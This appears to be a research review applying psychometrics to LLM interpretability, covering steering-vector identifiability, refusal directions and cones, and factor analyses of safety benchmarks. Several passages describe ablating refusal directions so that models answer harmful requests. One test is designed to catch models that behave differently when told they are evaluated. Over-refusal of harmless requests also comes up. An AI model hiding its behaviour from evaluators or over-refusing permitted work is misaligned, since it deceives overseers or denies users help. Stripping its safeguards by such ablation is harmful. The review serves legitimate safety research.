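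Psychometricians make the same distinction between loadings, which describe how a factor shows up in the items, and scoring weights, which describe how to estimate the factor from the items. They compute the weights by multiplying the loadings by the inverse of the items' correlation matrix, much as the formula above turns a difference in means into a probe. So a low cosine between a probe from one dataset and a difference in means from another is poor evidence of two components, because it compares weights with loadings.

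In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether one direction for risk-taking keeps its effect after another is removed. Steering four models with directions from descriptions of risk-loving people changed how they answered questionnaires about risk but not how they played two gambling games. Directions from the models' own choices in the games changed their play but not their answers. The two sets of directions were nearly orthogonal, and each kept 92 to 102% of its effect when the researchers removed the other. By this standard, risk-taking in these models has at least two components. Explicit instructions to take risks appeared to affect both, but they kept only 32% of their effect on the games once the researchers removed surface cues, such as a preference for larger quantities.

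### Why behaviour can't identify a unique direction

In the summed model, later layers depend only on the sum of the two coordinates. Adding (1, 0), (0, 1) or (3, −2) raises the sum by 1 in each case, so the model behaves identically, even though the last two vectors have a cosine of −0.55. The model's behaviour therefore can't determine which of them is "the" refusal direction. This is an identifiability problem, meaning that many answers fit the data equally well.

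Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a general version. The model picks its next token using a list of scores called logits. For small α, adding αv to an activation changes the logits by about αJv, where the matrix J (the Jacobian) holds the rate at which each logit changes with each coordinate. If some vector v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

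J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

Adding any multiple of v₀ to v therefore gives another steering vector with the same effect, and there are infinitely many of these.

The proof applies only where the linear approximation holds and a v₀ exists. The shape of J doesn't guarantee a v₀, since language models usually have many more logits than coordinates. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that activations in Llama-3.1-8B vary mainly along about 60 of 4,096 directions. But changes along the other directions could still affect later layers, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not verified the connection between low variance and lack of effect.

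They also added random orthogonal vectors to steering vectors for five traits, including truthfulness and politeness, in two models. A workshop version, *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, reports that the altered vectors had 95 to 100% of the original effect. The later version instead reports that trait scores differed by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which is negligible by the usual threshold. In another test, on different kinds of prompt, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

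The experiment supports the claim that a trait score can't single out one steering vector, but "behaviourally indistinguishable" is too strong a description of the results. The trait scores come from classifiers that rate the text, and the logits did change. For formality in Qwen2.5-3B, steering moved the logits by 44 units, and adding an orthogonal vector of the same length moved them by another 41. Venkatesh and Kurapath find it reassuring that replacing the steering vector with a random one made a bigger difference, 58 units. But two unrelated changes of 44 and 41 units would differ by √(44² + 41²), or about 60, so the orthogonal vector seems to have had an ordinary effect that the formality classifier didn't detect.

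This resembles rotation in factor analysis. With two or more factors, a researcher can replace the loadings Λ with ΛR and the factors θ with R⁻¹θ, and the predictions stay the same because ΛRR⁻¹θ = Λθ. Unlike a single factor, which can't be rotated, a single steering vector is still ambiguous if some directions have no effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath describe a closer parallel in an appendix, where they extend Elhage and colleagues' point from rotations of the residual stream to any invertible transformation of it. Such a transformation also changes the steering vector but not the outputs. It requires editing the model's weights, so it isn't a practical problem for steering.

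Psychometricians choose a rotation by preferring solutions in which each item loads on few factors, or by specifying the pattern of loadings in advance. The workshop version lists comparable assumptions that would make steering vectors identifiable: sparsity, statistical independence, validation in several environments, and consistency across layers. A difference in means is unambiguous because the prompts determine it completely, but whether the model uses that direction is an open question.

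### Why orthogonal directions can interact

If r and v are orthogonal unit vectors, ablating v at one layer leaves the score along r at that layer unchanged, since r·(x − (x·v)v) = r·x. The score along r can still change at later layers, so orthogonality doesn't establish that the two directions are independent. Suppose an activation is (1, 1), and the next layer adds half of the first coordinate to the second, giving (1, 1.5). If a researcher ablates the first coordinate before that layer, the layer's output is (0, 1), and the second coordinate is 1 instead of 1.5.

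Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, saw this in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They trained a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction, and found that ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion. Two directions r and v are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

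cos(x, r) = cos(x₋ᵥ, r) and cos(x, v) = cos(x₋ᵣ, v)

where x is the normal activation and x₋ᵥ is the activation when v is ablated at that layer and all earlier ones. Exact equality is unrealistic, so Wollschläger and colleagues trained directions with a penalty on the difference. They found several refusal directions that come close to meeting the criterion, as well as whole cones of directions that affect refusal.

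Representational independence is about how strongly each direction appears in the activations, so it doesn't establish that there are two separate mechanisms. In the summed model, ablating one coordinate doesn't change the other's value, yet both contribute to the same decision to refuse.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a test in which a researcher measures several traits, each by several methods. Convergent validity requires measures of the same trait to agree when the methods differ. Discriminant validity requires measures of different traits to agree less than measures of the same trait do, even when the different traits are measured by the same method. The test suits directions well. The traits are concepts such as honesty and refusal, the methods are datasets or prompt formats, and cosine similarity can measure agreement.

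Agreement between datasets is weak evidence for one component unless directions for different concepts are less similar (discriminant validity). For example, a cosine of 0.6 between honesty directions from two datasets doesn't support one component if honesty and politeness directions from the same dataset have a cosine of 0.8.

Function vectors fail this test badly, because they depend far more on question format than on the concept. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted them for seven word relations, such as antonym and synonym, from four Llama and Qwen models. Each vector is the sum of the outputs of a few attention heads that push the model towards the right answer. Vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same format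 had an average cosine of 0.90.

Opiełka and colleagues then chose heads whose outputs were similar for prompts that shared a relation, whatever their format. The resulting concept vectors group by relation, partly because the researchers chose the heads this way. The vectors' effects on behaviour are better evidence. In one example, the researchers steered the model towards giving an antonym for "salty". The function vector from English open-ended prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, but the one from multiple-choice prompts mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket. Concept vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points regardless of format.

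However, concept vectors usually had smaller effects, and they did little when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. The two kinds of vector also come from mostly different attention heads, sharing at most four of their top 20. A model can therefore have a stable representation of a concept while other, format-specific components have a larger effect on its output. These results are about word relations rather than safety concepts, but an honesty direction from a dataset with a single format could also be specific to that format.

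Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, applied Campbell and Fiske's ideas to vectors for six occupations, including two kinds of professor and a corporate lawyer. They built two vectors for each role, one from questions about its own field and one from questions about other fields. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two vectors for the same role had an average cosine of 0.79, against 0.37 for different roles. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.77 and 0.55. The vectors therefore showed convergent and discriminant validity in both models, though by a much smaller margin in Llama. Adding a role vector increased the share of answers in which Qwen played the role by up to 23 percentage points. In Llama, the increase was 7 points in one setting and indistinguishable from zero in the other two. Having both kinds of validity thus doesn't guarantee that a vector can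 control a model's behavior.

### Comparing directions with SAE features and human data

SAE features offer another check on what a steering vector represents. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, tested whether steering vectors for 950 concepts recover the SAE features for the same concepts in Gemma-2-2B. Across four ways of making the vectors and five layers, the matching feature was among the top 20 features at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. The vectors with the largest effects on behaviour were nearly orthogonal to the matching features.

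Shukla's result could mean that steering vectors don't represent the concepts they are named after, or that SAE features are a poor standard for judging them. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features that respond to the input from features that affect the output, and there is little reason to expect a steering vector to match the features that respond to the input. Identifiability is also a problem, since two nearly orthogonal vectors can have the same effect on a trait. Even a match would have been only correlational evidence, as *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out. Shukla's result still weakens the case for treating successful steering as proof that the concept has been found. Behaviour does provide some information about a model's internals, though. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) recovered part of the similarity structure of models'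 activations from their text outputs alone.

In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) looked for human psychometric structure in 14 variants of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. They used 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires, which measure 16 traits such as empathy, loneliness and extraversion. They gave a model one student's answers to one questionnaire and asked it to fill in the others as that student, so each prompt in effect served as a test-taker.

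Hsu and colleagues also computed a direction for each trait and checked whether traits that correlate in people have directions with high cosines. The match between the pattern of cosines and the pattern of human correlations was 0.66 in the largest Qwen chat model, and 0.42 and 0.37 in the next two. It was 0.14 or less in all seven base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. When they trained probes to predict the students' answers from activations, the predictions matched the human pattern more closely, at 0.73 to 0.84 in all nine models they tried, including two base models whose directions hardly matched it.

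The probe result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe trained on human answers can pick up structure from those answers rather than from the model. Hsu and colleagues ran the same procedure on synthetic data and found that it can exaggerate the correlations. Their study also examines how traits relate to each other, not whether any single trait is unidimensional.

### A full test on activations

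No published study appears to have run a full confirmatory and multi-group factor analysis on activations. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues come close, but they compare cosines instead of fitting a factor model. *Position* (2025) sets out the multi-group method for models' answers rather than their activations. *When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026) uses a language model's text embeddings to support factor analysis of human questionnaires.

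A test of honesty could use twelve probes as items, one for each combination of four kinds of dishonesty and three prompt formats. Each probe needs enough training data. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering vectors trained on 5 to 30 examples varied so much that they hid real differences between prompt types, while 200 to 500 examples gave nearly identical vectors each time. The probes would then score several thousand new answers from one model, with each answer treated as a test-taker. Many of these answers should be dishonest in only one way, and to varying degrees, because if every answer were honest or dishonest in all respects, the test would find a single factor whatever the model's internal structure.

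The researcher would then compare a one-factor model with a model that has four correlated factors, and with an extended bifactor model:

xᵢ = cᵢg + aᵢfₖ + bᵢmⱼ + εᵢ

Here g is general honesty, fₖ is specific to one kind of dishonesty, and mⱼ is specific to one format. Twelve items give 66 correlations, which leaves the one-factor model 54 degrees of freedom. Without the format factors, g could reflect shared wording rather than honesty. *When Respondents Are Scarce* handles a similar problem by checking whether the structure remains when the researchers remove common phrases or paraphrase every item. Researchers should also run the same factor analysis on probes trained with shuffled labels. All the probes read the same activations, which could produce a general factor even without a shared concept. If the shuffled-label probes produce an equally strong general factor, then g isn't honesty.

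A researcher would test invariance by applying the same probes to translated answers or later checkpoints, and checking for equal loadings and then equal intercepts. Different model families are harder to compare because each needs its own probes, whose units are arbitrary. A shared set of answers could set a common scale, but only if those answers are equally dishonest for both models, which is hard to arrange because honesty depends on what each model believes.

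SAE features could replace the probes as items, which would make the test less dependent on the researcher's datasets. But most features are zero on most prompts, so they are poorly suited to ordinary factor analysis. A feature's effects may also differ between contexts, which *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) investigates. If they do, the items themselves aren't invariant.

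The last step has to be an intervention, because the separate and summed models have identical activations for every request, and no factor analysis of those activations could tell them apart. A researcher would have to ablate the general direction and check whether the directions for particular kinds of dishonesty still change the model's behavior.

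## Whether safety test scores reflect one trait

In 2026, three teams published factor analyses of models' answers to safety tests and reached different conclusions. Zhang, Patel and colleagues concluded that safety is mainly one dimension (*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*). Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues chose three dimensions (*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*). Stewart and colleagues found that HarmBench alone needs more than one dimension, but they couldn't determine the exact number from their data.

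| | Zhang and colleagues | Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | Stewart and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-takers | 61 configurations of 16 models | 134 models | 81 models |
| Items | 315 harmful prompts in ten languages | About 5,000 items from eight benchmarks | 398 HarmBench items |
| Main criterion | Ratio of first to second eigenvalue | CFI and parallel analysis | Prediction of held-out responses |
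| Conclusion | Mainly one dimension | Three factors, of which two are robust | More than one dimension |

### One dimension in MultiJail

Zhang and colleagues used MultiJail, a set of prompts that try to elicit harmful answers in 18 categories, such as theft, weapons and self-harm. They ran every prompt ten times on each configuration, and GPT-5.2 judged whether the responses were safe. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, well above their cut-off of 3 for unidimensionality. On XSafety, another multilingual set, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

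The lower ratio on XSafety isn't strong evidence of a second trait, because Zhang and colleagues ran each XSafety prompt only once. A model that refuses a prompt 80% of the time may comply on that one run, and this randomness weakens the correlations between prompts. When they simulated models that differ on a single trait, the first component accounted for 24% of the variance with one run per prompt and 73% with ten.

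The high ratio on MultiJail is also hard to interpret because the 61 test-takers are only 16 models, most of them run at four sampling settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words. Two settings of the same model differed by about 0.044 in estimated safety, compared with 0.465 for different models with similar failure rates. The extra 45 test-takers therefore add little information about which behaviours go together. Zhang and colleagues refitted their IRT model to the 16 base models and got almost the same safety ranking, but that doesn't show there is only one dimension.

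A few unusually permissive models can create a dominant factor too. Configurations of xAI's Grok gave unsafe answers to between 5% and 28% of prompts, while no other configuration exceeded 12%. The eight Grok configurations without reasoning had the highest rates. Suppose that one model in eight scores two standard deviations below the rest in all 18 harm categories, and that the categories are otherwise unrelated. Any two categories would then correlate at 0.30, and in a large sample the first eigenvalue would be 8.9 times the second. That ratio is higher than the observed one, even though, among the other seven-eighths of the models, a model's score in one category would not help predict its score in another.

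The best evidence for one dimension in this study is that a single trait leaves little correlation between prompts unexplained. After Zhang and colleagues fitted their statistical model, the leftover correlations averaged 0.027 between prompts in the same category and 0.004 between prompts in different categories. However, the language models agreed only moderately on which categories were hardest, with a Kendall's W of 0.465 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). If one trait explained everything and every prompt distinguished equally well between models with more and less of it, all the models would find the same categories hardest, apart from chance differences.

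### Strictness, truthfulness and the effect of scoring

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues covered a wider range of behaviour. Their benchmarks included harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and questions that test truthfulness. They fitted a separate IRT model to each benchmark, which gave every language model eight ability scores, and then factor-analysed those scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explained 69%, with a CFI of 0.88, and three explained 77%, with a CFI of 0.97.

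| Factor | Benchmarks | What scored the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | String matching |

Refusal strictness is the most convincing of the three. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. Both correlate at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests. Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore also tend to refuse more harmless ones, and a developer can raise a model's average safety score by making it refuse more of everything.

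Strictness and truthfulness correlate at 0.01, so a single score can't represent both. But "truthfulness" may be the wrong name for the second factor, because it includes Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that a model should refuse. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the names as summaries of which benchmarks go together, not as validated constructs. Although the two factors are nearly uncorrelated, models that do well on the AHB benchmark, another set of harmful requests, tend to do badly on TruthfulQA, with a correlation of −0.56.

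The third factor could be a product of the scoring method. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only benchmarks that rely on string matching, which looks for set phrases in a response. A model that words its refusals unusually would get misleading scores on both, which could make the scores correlate. The type of scorer differs across all three factors, so the design can't separate traits from methods in the way Campbell and Fiske proposed.

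The checks of the factor structure in the study's appendices don't rule this out, because they all reuse the same scores. Rescoring the AdvBench responses with a language model would be a simple test. Some evidence already suggests that scoring matters. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from the same model more than once, the verdict changed on a median of 25% of TruthfulQA items, compared with 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items. They attribute the difference partly to the similarity scorer, which is sensitive to small changes near its threshold.

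A shared scorer is a poor explanation for the strictness factor, though. A judge that favoured some models' writing style would raise their scores on all four benchmarks, but models high on the strictness factor score higher on three and lower on OR-Bench-Hard.

Even without the scoring problem, the case for a third factor is weak. Parallel analysis retains three factors in one version and two in another. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted models directly to the individual items, letting each item load on every dimension. Adding a second dimension improved the log-likelihood of held-out models' responses by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. But BIC, a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters, favoured two dimensions. The researchers therefore treat "at least two" dimensions as the robust conclusion.

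### Different kinds of request in HarmBench

Stewart and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether refusing harmful requests is itself one trait. They started with four datasets from HELM Safety, a public comparison of models. On three of them, models passed 92 to 94% of items on average, which left too little variation to analyse. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67%, had enough. It contains 199 direct requests, 99 requests embedded in a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

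They compared IRT models by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the IRT model gave to the response that occurred. Lower is better. The best one-dimensional model scored 0.322, while a model with separate factors for direct, contextual and copyright requests scored 0.258. This means the geometric mean of p rose from 72% to 77%. A model with seven factors, one for each of HarmBench's topics, did only slightly better, at 0.255.

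Copyright accounts for much of the separation. The direct and contextual factors correlate at 0.785, but copyright correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues explain that whether a model reproduces a text depends mostly on whether it memorized the text in training, which differs from refusing a dangerous request.

They then removed the copyright items and compared one dimension with two. The two-dimensional model still predicted better on every random split of the data, but only slightly. Log-loss fell from 0.293 to 0.278, which means the typical probability given to the actual outcome rose from 75% to 76%. Direct and contextual requests therefore behave much like the two topics in the earlier test whose factors correlated at 0.83. They aren't strictly one trait, but a single score for both could reasonably be used to rank models.

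### Differences between developers

Stewart and colleagues tested 398 items for differential item functioning (DIF) between 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. When they matched models on overall ability, 13 items showed DIF. Only one did when they matched models on separate abilities for direct, contextual and copyright requests.

Matching models on total score can produce these flags. In a made-up example, developer A's models pass 80% of the ordinary harmful requests and 40% of the copyright ones, while developer B's models pass 70% of both. Both developers' models pass about 278 of the 398 items, so the analysis treats them as equally able. But B's models are 30 percentage points more likely to pass a typical copyright item, so many of those items will appear to favour B. Matching on copyright scores removes the flags because it compares B's models with others equally good at copyright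 requests.

But if B had trained its models specifically to refuse copyright requests, their copyright scores would rise along with their responses to each item, and the finer comparison would not show a real difference. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that the developers' models respond alike.

The number of flags also depends on the threshold. The counts of 13 and 1 come from a strict threshold that allows only a 5% chance of any false alarm in a set of items. A separate 5% threshold for each item gives 94 flags under overall matching and 50 under finer matching. Chance alone would produce about 20, so some differences between the developers probably remain. But the counts may be inflated, because models from one developer share training methods and aren't independent test-takers.

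### Why the studies disagree

Much of the difference between these results comes from the choice of test items. MultiJail contains harmful requests but doesn't test over-refusal or truthfulness, so it could not have shown that the three vary separately. Its single dimension may be much the same as the strictness factor that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found. They also treated HarmBench as measuring one ability. This seems to conflict with Stewart and colleagues, but the version Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used had 296 items and appears to leave out the copyright requests. On this reading, refusing ordinary harmful requests is close to one trait, but safety in the broader sense that includes over-refusal and truthfulness is not.

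Whether scores count as one dimension also depends on the criterion. The correlations between Stewart and colleagues' three factors (0.785, 0.603 and 0.451) have a first eigenvalue 3.9 times the second, so the three factors would count as one dimension by the cut-off that Zhang and colleagues used. The share of variance explained does not settle the question either. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports that one component explains 47.1% of the variance in 50 models' answers to human questionnaires, and describes it as dominant, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected a single factor that explained 47%.

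MultiJail is weaker evidence than its 1.9 million responses suggest, because models gave safe answers 87 to 98% of the time, depending on the category of harm. Stewart and colleagues dropped datasets with similarly high pass rates. Repeating each prompt ten times helps somewhat, since it distinguishes a model that refuses nine times out of ten from one that always refuses. But when most models pass nearly everything, the correlations depend heavily on the few that don't.

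Testing a wide range of models can push the result towards one factor, as in Hattie's example of children from ten school grades. This happens with ability tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) describes a single factor that explains 75% of the variance in ten capability benchmarks across 156 models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tested a very wide range of models, from a billion parameters to about a trillion, but one factor fitted their safety scores badly. The general difference between weak and strong models evidently doesn't account for most of the variation in safety.

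Small samples can make a common trait hard to detect. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) analysed agent-safety benchmarks with 18 models. In a rank-based version of the analysis, the first component explained 41% of the variance, but parallel analysis retained no factors. With so few models, this could mean either that there is no common trait or that there was too little data to detect one.

### From differences between models to a mechanism inside one

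Going beyond test scores, Zhang and colleagues infer that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism, rather than through a separate "safety circuit" learned for each topic. They cite Arditi and colleagues' work on a single refusal direction as independent support.

A single dimension in scores across models doesn't show that each model has a single refusal mechanism. The same pattern could appear if every model had 18 separate mechanisms, one for each category of harm. Say each mechanism's strength is the sum of the developer's overall effort on safety, with a standard deviation of 2 across models, and an independent part with a standard deviation of 1. Strengths for any two categories then correlate at 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, and the first eigenvalue is 73 times the second. Factor analysis would find one dominant dimension, but disabling the weapons mechanism in any of these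 models would leave its refusals of fraud requests intact.

In research on people, Borsboom and colleagues argue that inferring an individual's structure from a population's is a fallacy of division, the mistake of assuming that each part has the properties of the whole. The inference requires the extra assumption that the same model holds inside every individual, which data from a single round of testing can't check. They cite simulations by Peter Molenaar in which each person's responses over time followed a different factor structure. A model with one or two factors still fitted the population very well at any one moment, even when most of the individuals had some other structure.

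Finding several factors wouldn't settle the question either. HarmBench's copyright factor probably reflects what models have memorized, so it could appear even if every model had only one refusal mechanism. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also notes that factor analysis assumes the same loadings for every test-taker in a population, but that it is unclear what the population of language models is.

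A philosophical argument supports the inference. Weinberger argued that if a latent variable causes test scores, changing it must change at least one individual's scores, so it can't exist only as a difference between individuals. Borsboom replied in *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015) that a position on a latent variable is relative, like a place in a race. A cyclist who finishes first could have finished second with the same ride if someone else had ridden faster. But Borsboom finds a purely relative reading unsatisfying, because it makes research into, say, the genes behind intelligence hard to understand.

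Weinberger's view seems more natural for language models, since developers can retrain a model and watch its scores change. But meeting his requirement isn't enough to establish a shared mechanism. In the example with 18 mechanisms, more effort on safety would make any one model refuse more in every category. That effort would be a common cause acting within each model, as Weinberger requires, but the mechanisms would still be separate.

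Borsboom and colleagues use height as an example of a dimension that works the same way within and between people. Someone wearing platform shoes can reach the same shelf as a taller person. If making one model more cautious has the same effect as replacing it with a stricter model, then refusal resembles height in this respect, and differences between models are a better guide to how any one of them behaves.

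Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, then gave them 196 direct requests from HarmBench. They designed the experiment to detect models that hide their usual behaviour during tests, but it also bears on whether safety scores reflect one trait. The models' estimated refusal ability rose by a median of 1.69 units on the IRT scale. Under two versions of the instruction, a statistical check for unusual response patterns flagged 4 of 21 runs, so most of these models looked like ordinary but stricter ones. The check wrongly flags 10% of ordinary models. Under a third version, which gave the model an incentive, it flagged 7 of 10 runs, so the match isn't reliable. The check may also miss some differences when a model refuses almost everything.

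This is modest evidence that one dimension describes changes in a model's refusals as well as differences between models. It doesn't show that one mechanism produces them, because an instruction to be cautious about everything could strengthen 18 mechanisms at once. Arditi and colleagues provide more direct evidence for one mechanism because they intervened on activations, but their evidence doesn't depend on factor analysis of test scores. Wollschläger and colleagues provide equally direct evidence for several refusal directions.

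Researchers could also study how much answers vary within one model. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) suggests comparing this with the variation between models. Changing the sampling settings wouldn't create enough variation, because it barely changed the safety estimates in Zhang and colleagues' data. Researchers could learn more by training a model to refuse only weapons requests and measuring whether it also refuses fraud requests more often. If it didn't, it would be hard to argue that both kinds of refusal share a single mechanism in that model, even if one factor fitted the scores of all the other models well.

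## Refusal and the recognition of harm

Researchers have used activation interventions to study refusal more than almost any other safety concept. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* describes one difference-in-means direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal, because ablating it largely stops refusals and adding it induces them.

This claim is about whether the direction controls refusal. It leaves open whether directions from different datasets agree, and whether another direction could still produce refusals after this one is removed. The direction comes from comparing harmful requests, which chat models nearly always refuse, with harmless ones, which they mostly answer, so it can't separate recognizing harm from refusing.

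### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues require two things of a refusal direction. Adding more of it should steadily raise the probability of refusal, and ablating it should make the model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse, without changing how it handles harmless ones. They turned these requirements into a training objective and searched for directions by gradient descent, which improves a vector in many small steps.

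Ablating the trained directions had fewer side effects than ablating the differences in means. Ablating the difference in means lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the trained direction lowered it only to 56.7. The difference in means therefore seems to contain something besides refusal.

They then searched for whole regions in which every direction meets both requirements. They call such a region a concept cone:

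R = {λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0}

The edges b₁ to bₙ are unit vectors at right angles to each other. A two-dimensional cone is the quarter of a plane between two perpendicular edges. The weights on the edges can't be negative, because subtracting an edge could work against refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As they added dimensions, the effect of the weakest directions in the cone declined, though more slowly in larger models.

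A cone is weaker evidence for several components than it seems. Suppose later layers respond only to how far an activation extends along one "readout" direction w. Adding any vector at less than 90° to w then makes refusal more likely, so half of all directions meet the first requirement.

Ablation is harder to explain with a single readout. If harmful requests shift activations exactly along w, ablating a unit vector v removes a share cos²(v, w) of the refusal signal. The squared cosines between w and five perpendicular edges can't add up to more than 1, so at least one edge removes a fifth of the signal or less. A single readout could therefore produce a five-dimensional cone only if losing a fifth of the signal were enough to stop refusals. That seems unlikely, though it is possible because ablating at every layer can compound the loss. It would also explain why the weakest directions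 get worse as the cone grows.

The independent directions are better evidence. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a series of refusal directions, each representationally independent of the difference in means and of all the earlier ones. Each still affected refusal far more than a random vector did, although the effect shrank for later directions. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together suppressed refusal more than ablating one, whereas combining differences in means from several layers brought no improvement. Refusal therefore fails the "no remainder" test. The number of mechanisms is less clear, because the researchers trained every direction towards the same target responses, and they acknowledge that this may limit how distinct the results can be. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, used a different algorithm and found multi-dimensional refusal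 subspaces in Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, but it is still unknown how these relate to the subspaces from other methods.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

The cones all concern refusals of harmful requests, but models decline requests for other reasons too. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues compared 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Two concern the model's limits: requests for something it can't do, such as transcribing audio, and "humanizing" requests that treat it as a person. Two cover requests that are incomplete or too ambiguous to answer, and the last is over-refusal of harmless requests that sound dangerous. For each kind, the researchers computed a difference in means from 32 prompts that call for non-compliance and 32 harmless prompts, using the chat models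 Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B.

They report cosines between the directions for Gemma only. Typical values are 0.4 to 0.6, but they range from −0.06 (incomplete requests and over-refusal) to 0.92 (hate speech and help with crimes). Directions from separate samples of the same kind have average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between kinds. The directions form two clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities.

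The typical cosine is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because ten of the 11 directions start from the same pool of harmless prompts. If the average activations for harmless prompts and for two unrelated kinds of request were three points equally far apart, the directions from the harmless point to the other two would meet at 60°, a cosine of 0.5. Unrelated kinds of refusal could therefore produce the typical values.

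The shared pool can also create a false general factor. If we treat the published cosines as correlations, the first two eigenvalues are about 6.7 and 1.9. Their ratio of roughly 3.5 passes the usual rule of thumb for one dimension, but 11 unrelated kinds whose cosines were all 0.5 would have a ratio of 12. The evidence for real structure comes from the cosines far from 0.5.

The clusters mostly follow the type of refusal rather than the dataset, as Campbell and Fiske's test requires. Five of the 11 kinds of refusal come from the CoCoNot dataset. CoCoNot's safety direction has an average cosine of 0.85 with the four directions from SORRY-Bench, but only 0.64 with CoCoNot's other four. However, it has a cosine of only 0.66 with the general safety direction from a third dataset, WildGuardMix.

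### How many directions can act as one control

Although these directions differ, steering along them has similar effects. Joad and colleagues used 200 test prompts, chosen so that without steering, each model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. Strong steering along any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of each group. The results for Llama and Qwen were similar, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a much weaker effect.

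Any strong enough push towards refusal would make a model refuse everything, so this result alone is weak evidence for a shared control. The results at moderate strength are more informative. In Gemma, steering towards refusals of crime-related requests at a strength of 30 made the model refuse 98% of harmful prompts and 66% of harmless ones. The direction for humanizing requests gave almost the same rates, 100% and 66%, at a strength of 60. The two directions appear to offer much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, but the humanizing direction needs twice the strength.

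A single readout can explain this, as it did in the summed model. If refusal depends on w·x, adding αv changes the refusal signal by α(w·v), where w·v is the cosine between w and v if both are unit vectors. Two directions with a cosine of 0.5 between them can each have a cosine of 0.87 with w. Even 11 perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of 0.30 with w, and adding any one of them at about 3.3 times the strength would then change the refusal signal as much as adding w. The part of v perpendicular to w does not affect the readout, so very different directions can all cause refusal.

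The rest of v can still affect the wording of a refusal. When the researchers steered Gemma along the humanizing direction, it cited its own limits in every refusal, such as being unable to act in the physical world. Along the direction for incomplete requests, it treated the request as unclear in 76% of refusals, and along most safety directions it cited harm in nearly all of them. The pattern was weaker in the other two models. Llama, for example, most often refused on safety grounds when steered along the humanizing direction.

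The prompts' topics might have caused these differences in wording, so Joad and colleagues rewrote prompts to keep the topic but elicit a different kind of refusal. Rewriting safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals citing its limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites moved the count by only 4 to 7, and two did not change it as intended. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing, but only one of the six results clearly supports this.

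The trade-off also differs slightly between directions. With weak steering in Llama, the directions for crime-related and incomplete requests both raised refusals of harmless prompts from 26% to about 30%. But refusals of harmful prompts rose from 44% to 60% with the crime direction and only to 46% with the incomplete-request direction. The test had 100 harmful prompts, so chance could explain part of this gap. Still, such a difference would matter most with weak steering, since few developers want a model that refuses everything.

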